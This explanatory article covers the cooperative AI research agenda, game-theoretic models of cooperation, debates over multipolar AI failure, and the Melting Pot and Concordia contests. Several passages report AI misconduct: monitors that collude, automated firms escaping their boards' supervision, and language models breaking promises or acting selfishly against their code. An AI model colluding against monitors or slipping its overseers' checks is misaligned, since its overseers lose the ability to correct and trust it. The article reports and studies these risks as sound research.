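# DeepMind's cooperative AI research agenda and the Cooperative AI Foundation

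## What the 2020 paper proposed, and how it separated cooperation from alignment

Cooperative AI is a field of AI research that aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its problems range from driverless cars changing lanes in heavy traffic to states preparing together for a pandemic. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out the field's scope and asked AI researchers to treat cooperation as a goal of its own, alongside safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness.

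Allan Dafoe, the lead author, was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. His seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one of them, Kate Larson, was also at the University of Waterloo. They date their first draft to August 2019. In September 2020 some of them announced a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The call for papers, NeurIPS's *CoopAI2020* (2020), already listed the abilities the paper discusses at length (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) and the dangers of exclusion, collusion and coercion. The workshop met online on 12 December, and the paper's current draft is dated 15 December 2020.

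The Oxford centre is now called GovAI. According to its summary of the paper, GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the work led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. Dafoe has since moved to Google DeepMind, where he is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, according to GovAI's *Team* page. His older title, Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, appears in a biography dated July 2024 in Dafoe's *Select Recorded Talks*. Another author, Thore Graepel, left for the biotechnology company Altos Labs and has returned to Google DeepMind. He is also a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to its *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*.

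### Common, mixed and conflicting interests

Dafoe and colleagues define a cooperation problem as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. How much they can gain depends on how far their interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. Cooperation is impossible in games of pure conflicting interest, such as chess, because one player's gain always comes with the other's loss. Most situations are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a sale but disagree about the price. These situations create problems of trust and commitment because each side can gain from making a deal and also from cheating on it.

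Pure conflict is rare among possible games. When two players have two options each, each player can rank the four outcomes from best to worst in 24 ways, which gives 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on either player's two options leaves the game unchanged, so dividing by four gives the 144 distinct games in Robinson and Goforth's catalogue, which Dafoe and colleagues use. Only 6 of them are pure conflict in the strict sense, where the second player's ranking is the exact reverse of the first's.

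Total conflict is impossible with more than two players. If A's gains are always B's losses, and B's gains are always C's losses, then A and C gain and lose together, so they have a reason to cooperate. Even two players who rank the outcomes in opposite order may find a deal if one cares more than the other. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Bob, while the alternative is worth 1 to Bob and nothing to Ann. If Ann can pay Bob 2, both prefer the first outcome with the payment to the alternative.

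The count gives each of the 144 games the same weight, although some arise more often than others in real life. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world too.

AI research had nevertheless won much of its fame in games of pure conflict, such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. The 2020 paper analysed citations to see whether this emphasis on conflict extended beyond a few celebrated results. It used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers by how the agents' interests related, then measured how often papers from different fields cited each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), around 10–15% of papers' multi-agent citations were to work on conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

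The gap is wide enough to remain even if a fair number of papers were missorted. Sorting by keyword certainly misplaces some, because a paper about winning at chess can contain the same keyword as one that uses chess to study something else. The authors call the method a rough proxy. Even at 15%, conflict accounted for a small minority of the citations, so the result is evidence that machine learning leaned towards conflict more than neighbouring fields did, but it does not establish that the field neglected everything else.

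There was a good technical reason for the lean towards zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy with the best worst-case outcome is also part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. A linear program can find such a strategy in polynomial time. If there are several equilibria, they are interchangeable, so a player does not need to guess which one the opponent will choose. These properties do not generally hold in mixed-motive games. Still, work on conflict has sometimes carried over. For example, counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research, later improved algorithms for mixed-motive settings.

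By 2020, researchers had already taken up Hanabi and Overcooked, games in which all players share one goal, and had begun to study mixed-motive problems such as alliance politics and tax policy. Kraus had argued in 1997 for studying mixed-motive problems as well as those with purely common interests. Dafoe and colleagues describe their contribution as a bet. They thought that researchers in AI, economics, biology and political science were failing to have useful conversations because they lacked a common vocabulary and goal, and that naming a field would start those conversations.

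### From two drivers to a pandemic

The paper's smaller example is traffic. Car A wants to cross several lanes, and car B is willing to make room, but only if A keeps moving and doesn't settle in B's lane. For the individual, the task is to build a car that can credibly promise to keep moving and can tell when another car's promise is credible. A social planner would ask what congestion charge would most improve everyone's welfare, and whether a navigation app could route drivers so that they all do better than if each chose alone, while each still has a reason to follow the app.

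The two points of view call for different methods. A designer working for one individual optimises an agent's behaviour and considers how others will respond. A planner dealing with a large population studies the behaviour that the population as a whole settles into, an approach Dafoe and colleagues liken to statistical physics, and looks for a policy, norm or institution that would improve it. The planner's side of the agenda is the closest to governance, and much of it concerns people using AI as a tool.

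The larger example is pandemic preparedness. COVID-19 killed millions and did damage that the paper puts in the tens of trillions of dollars, yet states still struggle to prepare for the next disease. They would all gain from shared surveillance data, pooled supplies and joint work on vaccines. But they have to report outbreaks honestly and agree on who pays when both the expected harm and the ability to pay are unequal. In a crisis, each government also comes under great pressure to keep supplies it had promised to share. The paper concedes that such global problems will not be the field's immediate concern. The example illustrates how much states could gain from cooperating, but it contains no evidence that better AI would have changed what governments did in 2020.

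Cooperation also depends on who the parties are. Machines can exchange far more information than people can, respond more quickly to one another's strategies, and develop signalling systems that humans find hard to interpret. But their ability to cooperate can also be brittle. Self-driving cars that dealt well with other autonomous vehicles had trouble with human drivers who asserted themselves by inching forward at intersections. An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself may therefore do badly with other kinds of partners. Organisations add a further complication because their own members can be in conflict.

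Cooperation depends on inherited vocabularies, norms, precedents and protocols. A bad convention can be an equilibrium as easily as a good one, because once everybody follows it, nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Dafoe and colleagues worried that AI systems, as they spread through society, would lock in such conventions before anyone had compared the alternatives. They wanted deployed systems to be "forward compatible" with later advances. They based this warning on how conventions generally work, not on a documented case. The deployment they anticipated has since happened. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), describes organisations as rapidly deploying AI agents and devotes a section to failures in the interaction between agents.

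### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Suppose two people each let an AI assistant manage their email, and the assistants have to arrange a meeting. Each person is a principal, someone on whose behalf an AI agent acts. AI alignment is usually concerned with vertical coordination, which here means getting each assistant to do what its own principal wants. The assistants also face a problem of horizontal coordination, because they have to settle on a time that suits both principals.

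Dafoe and colleagues focus Cooperative AI on horizontal coordination and place alignment largely outside it. They define the field as taking agents' fundamental preferences as given. If alignment succeeds, a person and that person's AI agent have purely common interests, which makes them an edge case among cooperation problems. If alignment falls short, the remedy is control, meaning ways of making the human's preferences prevail anyway. Dafoe and colleagues do not consider control a main concern of the field either. They think that alignment research gives too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

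The prisoner's dilemma shows why aligning agents with their principals need not make the agents cooperate. For example, two fishing companies might each deploy an agent that is perfectly faithful to its company. If both agents limit the catch, each company earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, its company earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each agent earns more for its own company by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both overfish and each company earns 1 instead of 3, even though both agents are perfectly faithful.

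The line between the two problems is less clean than the example suggests. The authors themselves list alignment among the areas their field draws on, and they describe the relation between a person and an AI assistant as a cooperation game in its own right. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter in a personal capacity, crossed the line too when he reviewed a shorter article by Dafoe and others on the same agenda. Shah wanted to know how cooperative ability could make a catastrophe for humanity less likely, and he saw three routes:

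- An AI system that cooperates well with agents of any kind should fall less often into the traps of multi-agent life, such as open conflict, failed bargains and races to make binding commitments first.
- A system that is good at cooperating with humans in particular should be easier to align with its own principal, and should also deal better with everyone else.
- AI that promotes cooperation among others, humans included, could help with biological risks, nuclear war and climate change.

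Shah felt best about helping others to cooperate, where he saw the most room for improvement, and regarded the rest as almost special cases of it. The claim about cooperation with humans fits poorly with the 2020 division of labour between cooperation and alignment research. If understanding people well makes a system easier to align, then research on horizontal coordination also helps with vertical coordination, and alignment is outside the field only as a matter of emphasis.

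The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter illustrates a failed bargain with an example from work by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk. One player proposes a division of $10, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. An observer sees that a certain responder always refuses offers below $4. The responder may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it may have committed itself in advance to refusing. Both explanations fit the record, however long it grows, but they predict different responses to a low offer in a single game with no future rounds. A proposer who believes the reputation explanation offers $1 and expects the responder to accept. If the responder has in fact committed itself, it refuses and both get nothing. The proposer may have been completely loyal to its principal and still failed because it had the wrong model of the responder.

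Shah was less sure about the method. The article favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by interacting with one another. Shah found that plausible but could imagine that it would be better to pretrain a large language model and then use human judgments to fine-tune it to be cooperative.

### Would good alignment be enough?

On 31 March 2021, Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more dramatic case for work on interaction. His post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause. In the main one, companies adopt software that automates management, and firms that hold back fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web"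 that needs no outside input. Courts find no harm to consumers because goods are cheap and plentiful. Boards can no longer tell whether the firms still serve anyone, and industry eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

In his post, Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of dropping out as they did in the earlier version. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives the outcome, and it hardly matters who carries out which step. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Correcting one AI system or one company might fail in the same way. He proposes giving the agents strong preferences against the marginalisation of humans, and reducing the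 competitive pressure through more cooperative ways of interacting. He thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and arguably necessary.

In the discussion that followed, several people who work on AI risk disputed the lesson. They agreed that the world would be better if people struck mutually beneficial deals more often, but argued that aligning each system well with its own principal would resolve most such stories. A firm run by aligned AI would compete and produce as hard as any other, then give the proceeds to shareholders, who would spend some of the money on their own survival. An aligned chief executive would tell the board if things were going wrong. Aligned advisers would warn governments of coming extinction, and only a handful of powers would need to agree to stop it. They also argued that actors who show restraint lose ground to competitors slowly. If the average actor reinvests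 99% of its income and a more humane one reinvests 95%, the humane one loses no more than about half its share of the economy while that economy grows ten-thousandfold.

They also criticized cooperation as a cause to work on. Better cooperation helps people face their problems, but it also speeds up human activity, the source of most future problems. Greater intelligence has the same drawback. On this view, better cooperation is more worthwhile than some improvements and less worthwhile than others, such as more accurate beliefs, and deserves no special status.

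Critch accepted most of the second point and denied ever having thought that cooperation was the whole problem. In his view, the failure would be a failure to cooperate *on alignment*, and avoiding it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. He did not concede the first point, arguing that alignment comes in degrees and that a board can trade some of it away. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and takes correction. The meetings slow the company down and rivals have dropped theirs, so the board drops them too, perhaps after a warning from the system itself. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but none can risk being the only one to keep them. Critch added that companies already have strong reasons to make AI do what they want, so one more researcher would do more good working on bargaining between companies than on alignment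 within them.

The objectors replied that a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a clear case of misalignment. The disagreement was therefore partly about what "misalignment" means. It also depended on how much a company loses by keeping its AI well supervised, which nobody in the exchange had measured. If the loss is small, competition gives companies little reason to reduce supervision, and alignment research is the more direct approach. If checks become slow and costly as systems grow more capable, Critch's boards face a true prisoner's dilemma, and someone has to work on the agreement between them.

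The objection is weaker in a military version of the scenario. Two governments give control of their weapons to AI systems that are loyal but bargain badly. Each system commits itself to instant retaliation and assures its government, in good faith, that this is the safest course. The two commitments lead to a war that moves too fast for anyone to intervene. The objectors found this implausible because a system fit to control weapons should be able to forecast such a disaster and report the risk. But leaders might hand over control because a system had done well at other tasks, without knowing how it bargains. Finding that out beforehand would require research on horizontal coordination, specifically tests of how AI systems behave towards one another when their interests conflict.

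## Four abilities needed for cooperation, and how each can be misused

Agents who would all gain from cooperating can still fail to cooperate if they misjudge one another, lack a way to agree on a plan, or have good reason to distrust each other's promises. Dafoe and colleagues group the remedies under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate each with a game in which two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time between two options. The table gives Row's payoff first.

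| Game (first option / second option) | Both take the first | Row first, Column second | Row second, Column first | Both take the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided assurance (C / D) | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt (Stag / Hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (Swerve / Straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Cooperate / Defect) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

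### Understanding

In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If Row thinks Column will choose C with probability p, C is worth p − 0.1(1 − p) to Row and D is worth 1 − p. C is the better choice for Row only if p is above 11/21, or about 0.52.

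If Row knows nothing about Column, Row might treat Column's choice as a coin toss and pick D. But Column picks C, so they get 0 and 0.5 when they could have had 1 each. To avoid this, Row only needed to know that Column prefers C.

People's real preferences are hard to find out. An AI system can infer what people want from what they do, but the inference is often of little use unless the system starts with good assumptions about how people make decisions. People may also misrepresent their preferences if they have something to gain. Another open problem is how agents could discover a cooperative arrangement that nobody has tried, since they would have to imagine it rather than learn from experience that it works.

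More understanding sometimes makes cooperation harder. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, both will defect in the last round because there is no later round in which to punish them. Cooperating in the ninth round then can't change what happens in the tenth, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning works only if each player knows that the other knows the length of the game, and so on for as many steps as there are rounds. Players with less insight into each other could cooperate for longer.

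Software agents may also be able to simulate one another. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can give up some of their payoff to do this. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

### Communication

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can know each other's preferences perfectly and still fail to catch a stag, because both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. If a player thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of p − 1.2(1 − p), while hunting hare always yields 0. Hunting stag is therefore better only if p is above 6/11, or about 0.55.

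Row can solve the problem by saying "Stag", provided Column understands and believes it. Column then does best by hunting stag, which gives Row a reason to hunt stag too. Row also has nothing to gain by lying, since a player who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does.

Talk is less useful when interests conflict. In Chicken, one driver can announce that they will go straight, and the other can pretend not to have heard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who has promised to cooperate still earns more by defecting. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested language models in one-shot games where every player first announced a move in public, and found that the models easily broke their promises out of self-interest. Announcements are therefore more useful in games like the Stag Hunt, where a player who is believed does best by keeping their word.

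Dafoe and colleagues also ask how machines and people could develop a shared language. The codes that artificial agents develop among themselves usually lack features of human language such as compositionality, which means building new meanings from reusable parts. Another problem is how to share only the information a deal requires. For example, cryptographic methods could let medical researchers learn from many patients' records without seeing them.

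In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described a version of this for bargaining. Each party puts an AI delegate into a sealed box, the delegates negotiate, and the only thing that comes out is a deal or the news that there isn't one. Bargainers often hold back information for fear that the other side will use it against them, and the box would remove much of that fear.

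### Commitment

In Chicken, each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves. If neither can predict the other, in the symmetric equilibrium each swerves half the time, and they crash one time in four. Swerving is then worth ½(1) + ½(0.5) = 0.75, and going straight is worth ½(1.5) + ½(0) = 0.75, so neither driver can do better by changing.

Now suppose Row can visibly lock the steering wheel. Column's best reply is to swerve, so Row gets 1.5 and Column gets 0.5. The crash is no longer possible and the total rises from 1.5 to 2, but Column does worse than before. If each driver locks the wheel before seeing what the other has done, both get 0.

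The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before either discovers that the demands are incompatible.

In Chicken, if each driver is equally likely to commit first and they never both commit, each expects a payoff of 1. If both commit by accident with probability k, the expected payoff falls to 1 − k. Commitment devices therefore leave both drivers better off than the original 0.75 only if such collisions happen less than a quarter of the time.

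Dafoe and colleagues propose research on languages for writing commitments that software can carry out, and on algorithms for choosing the best commitment. A system also has to be able to do what it promises, which is the subject of *Empty Commitments* (2026). For example, an assistant with no memory between sessions can't keep a promise to follow up next week.

### Institutions

Like the two fishing companies, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect, and with these payoffs each gets 0. Row could change this by making a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column would then get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so both would cooperate. If Row instead committed to cooperate unconditionally, Column would defect and get 1.5, leaving Row with −0.5.

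A conditional commitment needs something to make it binding, often an institution such as a court that enforces contracts. Institutions in the paper's sense also include informal norms and conventions. Sometimes separate promises are enough. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, each participating American state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

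Repetition also changes the game. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperating forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while defecting now earns 1.5 once and 0 afterwards. Cooperation is stable if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1.5, that is, if δ is at least 1/3. If players discount the next round only because it might not happen, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough.

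The paper's example of a strategy that sustains cooperation is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. With these payoffs, its threat to retaliate is not quite credible. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns exploiting each other, and a player with δ above 1/3 would do better to forgive and return to cooperation. Permanent retaliation is a credible threat because nobody gains by being the only one to stop defecting, but a single mistake then ends cooperation for good.

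The threshold of 1/3 assumes that each player always sees exactly what the other did, but mistakes are likely in practice. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players, and that contracts leave cases uncovered and cost money to enforce.

Dafoe and colleagues want algorithms that can predict which norms will work well, and agents that can apply a norm with unfamiliar partners and in unfamiliar circumstances. They also suggest that people could state what an institution should achieve and let an AI system design it. The system might produce a voting rule that performs better than existing ones but that hardly anyone can understand. How acceptable that would be depends on whether people value elections for their results or for a procedure simple enough to check.

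### Collusion, coercion and rivalry

The driver who swerves in Chicken loses because the other driver became better at commitment. Dafoe and colleagues discuss several harms that better cooperative abilities can cause. The most direct is harm to people outside the cooperating group. For instance, online black markets use cryptocurrency and reputation systems to help criminals trust one another.

In price-fixing, outsiders can lose more than the cooperators gain. Suppose two sellers can each supply an item for $2. One customer would pay up to $10 for it and another up to $4. Competition pushes the price down to about $2, so the customers gain about $8 and $2. If the sellers agree to charge $10, they sell one item and make $8 between them, while the customers lose their combined gain of $10. The paper cites economists and legal scholars who argue that pricing algorithms could make such collusion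 more likely, even without explicit communication.

The same problem arises in AI safety, where some schemes use one AI system to watch another, or several to vote on whether an action is acceptable. These schemes fail if the systems collude. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this was probably one of the biggest downsides of the research programme from a safety perspective.

All four abilities can also serve coercion directly. An agent that understands its partner's needs also knows that partner's weaknesses. Learning to communicate when interests conflict involves learning to send messages that others take to be honest, a skill that also helps an agent lie. A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible, and knowledge of how to design institutions can help someone build one that enforces obedience.

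However, coercion can't simply be removed, because cooperation often depends on it. Players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate because each threatens to stop, and a contract works because breaking it brings a penalty. Competition between groups has also been one of the main ways people and other organisms became good at cooperating within groups. Training AI teams against one another may therefore make them better at both teamwork and conflict.

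### Would better cooperation help overall?

Despite these risks, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to improve welfare overall. They support this with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

They first argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. They think the direct benefits will often be larger if many people gain the ability. But "second-order" describes how the harm arises, not how large it is. In the price-fixing example, customers lose $10 so that the sellers can gain $8.

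The word "broadly" matters because customers who also become better at organising might bargain the price down or bring in another seller. Broad improvement is less help to those who can't bargain at all. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, raised the case of farm animals, which may have suffered enormously as human cooperation improved. Dafoe agreed that this was a good example of exclusion and saw it as a possible warning for humans, if AI systems come to cooperate much better with each other than with people. He still thought the hypothesis was probably true, and compared it to the case for trade, which can hurt people who lose business to a new partner but benefits nearly everyone in the end.

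The second theoretical argument is that gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard and remain evenly matched, while gains in cooperative ability add up. Dafoe and colleagues say the argument holds best when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. They extend it to destructive abilities by appealing to deterrence, and observe that the world has not seen more destruction since the invention of nuclear weapons.

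*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that equal military gains cancel out. Suppose two opposing armies both double in size. If they are small, the extra soldiers mainly help the attacker, who can send more of them through unguarded parts of the border. If they are already large, the defender can cover the whole border and benefits more from the increase. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected a similar pattern in cybersecurity as both sides get better at finding software flaws. Equal gains can therefore make an attack more attractive for a time, even if they eventually favour defence.

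Deterrence can also require expensive arsenals and still leave a risk of war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they then need large arsenals to keep the peace, and any wars that still happen are large. The absence of a nuclear war does not show how large the risk was. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Cold War brinkmanship had arguably been worse for humanity in expectation than the world wars.

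The paper's version of Chicken is another counterexample. When only one driver can commit, the pair gets a total of 2. When both gain the same ability to make threats and commit at once, they crash and get a total of 0.

The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to win out over smaller, parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and states. This is good evidence that cooperation makes groups powerful but weaker evidence about welfare, since a large empire can outcompete its neighbours and treat its subjects badly. Dafoe and colleagues also say that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions, in which case the same history also shows groups becoming more successful at rivalry.

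The hypothesis could still be true, because the gains from cooperation could be much larger than all these harms combined. But the arguments give no way to estimate the gains or the harms, and they are much more convincing for some abilities than for others.

### Can the useful abilities be separated?

The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to the problem with a policy of "differential progress". It wants to fund research that advances abilities which raise social welfare in a wide range of situations, relative to abilities that are just as useful for deception, manipulation or disempowering others. This requires a way to tell the two kinds of ability apart.

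Dafoe and colleagues suggested that cheap talk might favour cooperation, because a listener who gains nothing from a channel can ignore it. They also suggested that contracts might be safer than one-sided commitments, because everyone bound by a contract has to agree to it. But ignoring a channel protects only listeners who realise that it is harming them. Requiring consent protects the parties to a contract from being threatened into a bad deal by a device like the locked steering wheel, but it doesn't protect outsiders, such as the customers of companies that agree to fix prices.

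The Center on Long-Term Risk favours safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two states might agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting one. The aim is to reduce the harm from conflict while each side bargains as it would have before.

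A change to Chicken shows why that last condition is essential. Suppose a safety system makes a crash worth 0.4 to each driver instead of 0. If they drive as before, each driver's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.85. But if they respond to the milder crash by taking more risks, each swerves only one time in six at the new equilibrium and expects about 0.58, which is worse than having no safety system. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants to know how an agent could prove to others that it won't demand more because conflict has become less harmful, which is still an open question.

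In March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin presented what they called early-stage work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence at a seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series. They argued that the Foundation could not know whether it was making differential progress without a rigorous measure.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) has since defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains across many environments and with many kinds of partner. It uses only settings in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. This makes a high score easy to interpret, but an agent that earns one by understanding its partners well could use the same skill to cheat them elsewhere. A test of differential progress would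 also need settings where agents can gain by cheating, to show whether a training method improves cooperation more than exploitation.

Measures of ability also leave out what an agent is inclined to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, makes this distinction and offers funding for research into how far differential development, the Foundation's main safeguard, is possible at all. Inclinations are no easier than abilities to sort into good and bad. A companion call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation in one context and cause conflict in another.

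The games help explain why rational agents might fail to cooperate and which remedy fits which failure. For example, an announcement that solves the Stag Hunt doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The games are less useful for understanding agents that don't simply pursue their own payoffs. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference* notes that the ability to make credible commitments and disclose private information won't prevent a conflict between agents that want one, perhaps out of spite. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, add that much of the theory of cooperation neglects the complexity of individuals and their environment, largely to keep the mathematics manageable.

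The modeller also chooses the payoffs. If a player who hunted stag alone lost 0.1 instead of 1.2, they would need to be only about 9% confident that the other player would hunt stag, instead of 55%. Researchers can't use this kind of calculation to find out which payoffs AI agents will face when companies deploy them, or how often the agents will respond as a rational player would. They have to put the agents together and observe them.

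## Experiments on cooperation by DeepMind and others since 2020

Dafoe and colleagues called for training environments in which cooperative abilities would be "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". DeepMind published its first large attempt the next year, when *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 test scenarios in small game worlds. In one game, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries grow poorly if nobody stops to clean the river.

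Developers could train their agents in a game for as long as they liked, but the agents were then tested with partners they had never met. The trained agents were the majority in some tests and a minority in others, where they had to learn the conventions of the rest of the group. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own.

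Twenty-three teams later entered a Melting Pot contest with 51 unseen scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to infer each entry's abilities from its scores. Cooperation was not crucial to success in the contest. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, and some lower-scoring entries were better cooperators. The winning team had reportedly hard-coded its agent's behaviour for particular games.

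### From trained agents to language models

Melting Pot left out language. An agent trained in one of its games can't play another because the observations and actions differ. A language model can at least attempt any situation that someone can describe to it. In the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, Shah suggested fine-tuning such a model on human judgments.

Concordia is DeepMind's open-source library for simulating social scenes with language models, which don't need fine-tuning. Each agent has a memory, receives a description of its surroundings and describes the action it is attempting in ordinary language. A "game master", which also runs on a language model, determines what happens and tells the agents what they observe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of version 2.0 is dated August 2025.

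### The Concordia Contest

The Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest on an earlier version of Concordia at NeurIPS 2024 and ran it with researchers from MIT, Cambridge and other universities. The contest had five kinds of scene: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, workers deciding whether to strike, and reality-show contestants playing games such as Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In the strike scene, the boss raises everyone's wages if enough workers stay away, but each worker can earn that day's pay by turning up.

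All entries ran on the same language model, the small, 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Teams wrote only the code around it, which could give the agent a better memory, do calculations or change the model's prompts. This kept richer teams from winning by buying a better model.

For two months, teams could test their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final submissions on 14 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen, with different settings and partners. Some partners were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. As in Melting Pot, an agent was sometimes in the majority and sometimes a visitor. The organisers also included a few groups of uncooperative partners, to see whether agents would notice that there was nothing to gain from cooperating.

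The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result in a scenario) to 1 (the best possible). Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average came close to 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent".

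Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, with each demand lowering the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organisers labelled the scenarios before the contest, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The logs also showed agents getting distracted from their task, or acting selfishly when their code was meant to make them act otherwise.

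The top five entries and the baseline then played a final round against one another. The leader of the first phase finished last, below the baseline, and the entry that had placed fourth won. The first-phase ranking was evidently a poor guide to how well the best agents would do when partnered with each other.

The average score is weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger than Gemma 2. It is hard to interpret even for Gemma 2, because the model sometimes failed to produce any meaningful output, which is a different problem from being bad at cooperation. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios. They may have fitted their code to those scenarios, as the Melting Pot winner had fitted its agent to particular games.

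### Competitions that reward harming rivals

Contests that rank entrants who play against each other can also reward them for harming opponents, as Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's July 2026 post *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose an agent can secretly take 100 points from an opponent without losing any itself. Its designer has no reason to make it do so if prizes depend on points, but does if they depend on rank, because the opponent may drop below it in the table. It would even be worth giving up a few points to do this. With only two entrants, ranking turns any game into pure conflict, however much both could have gained by cooperating.

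Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Agents from group A play only against agents from group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. Agents then never play against anyone they are ranked with, so hurting an opponent brings no advantage.

Using two rankings provides less information, because with 40 entrants each agent meets 20 opponents instead of 39. The incentive for spite could also return if an outsider combined the two rankings and people took the combined table seriously. Oesterheld thinks that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, but expects complex games to offer more.

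The six finalists in the Concordia contest played against one another and were also ranked against one another, which is the structure Oesterheld warns about. The temptation was probably small, because the teams had to submit their agents before they knew who would reach the final.

### The Habermas Machine

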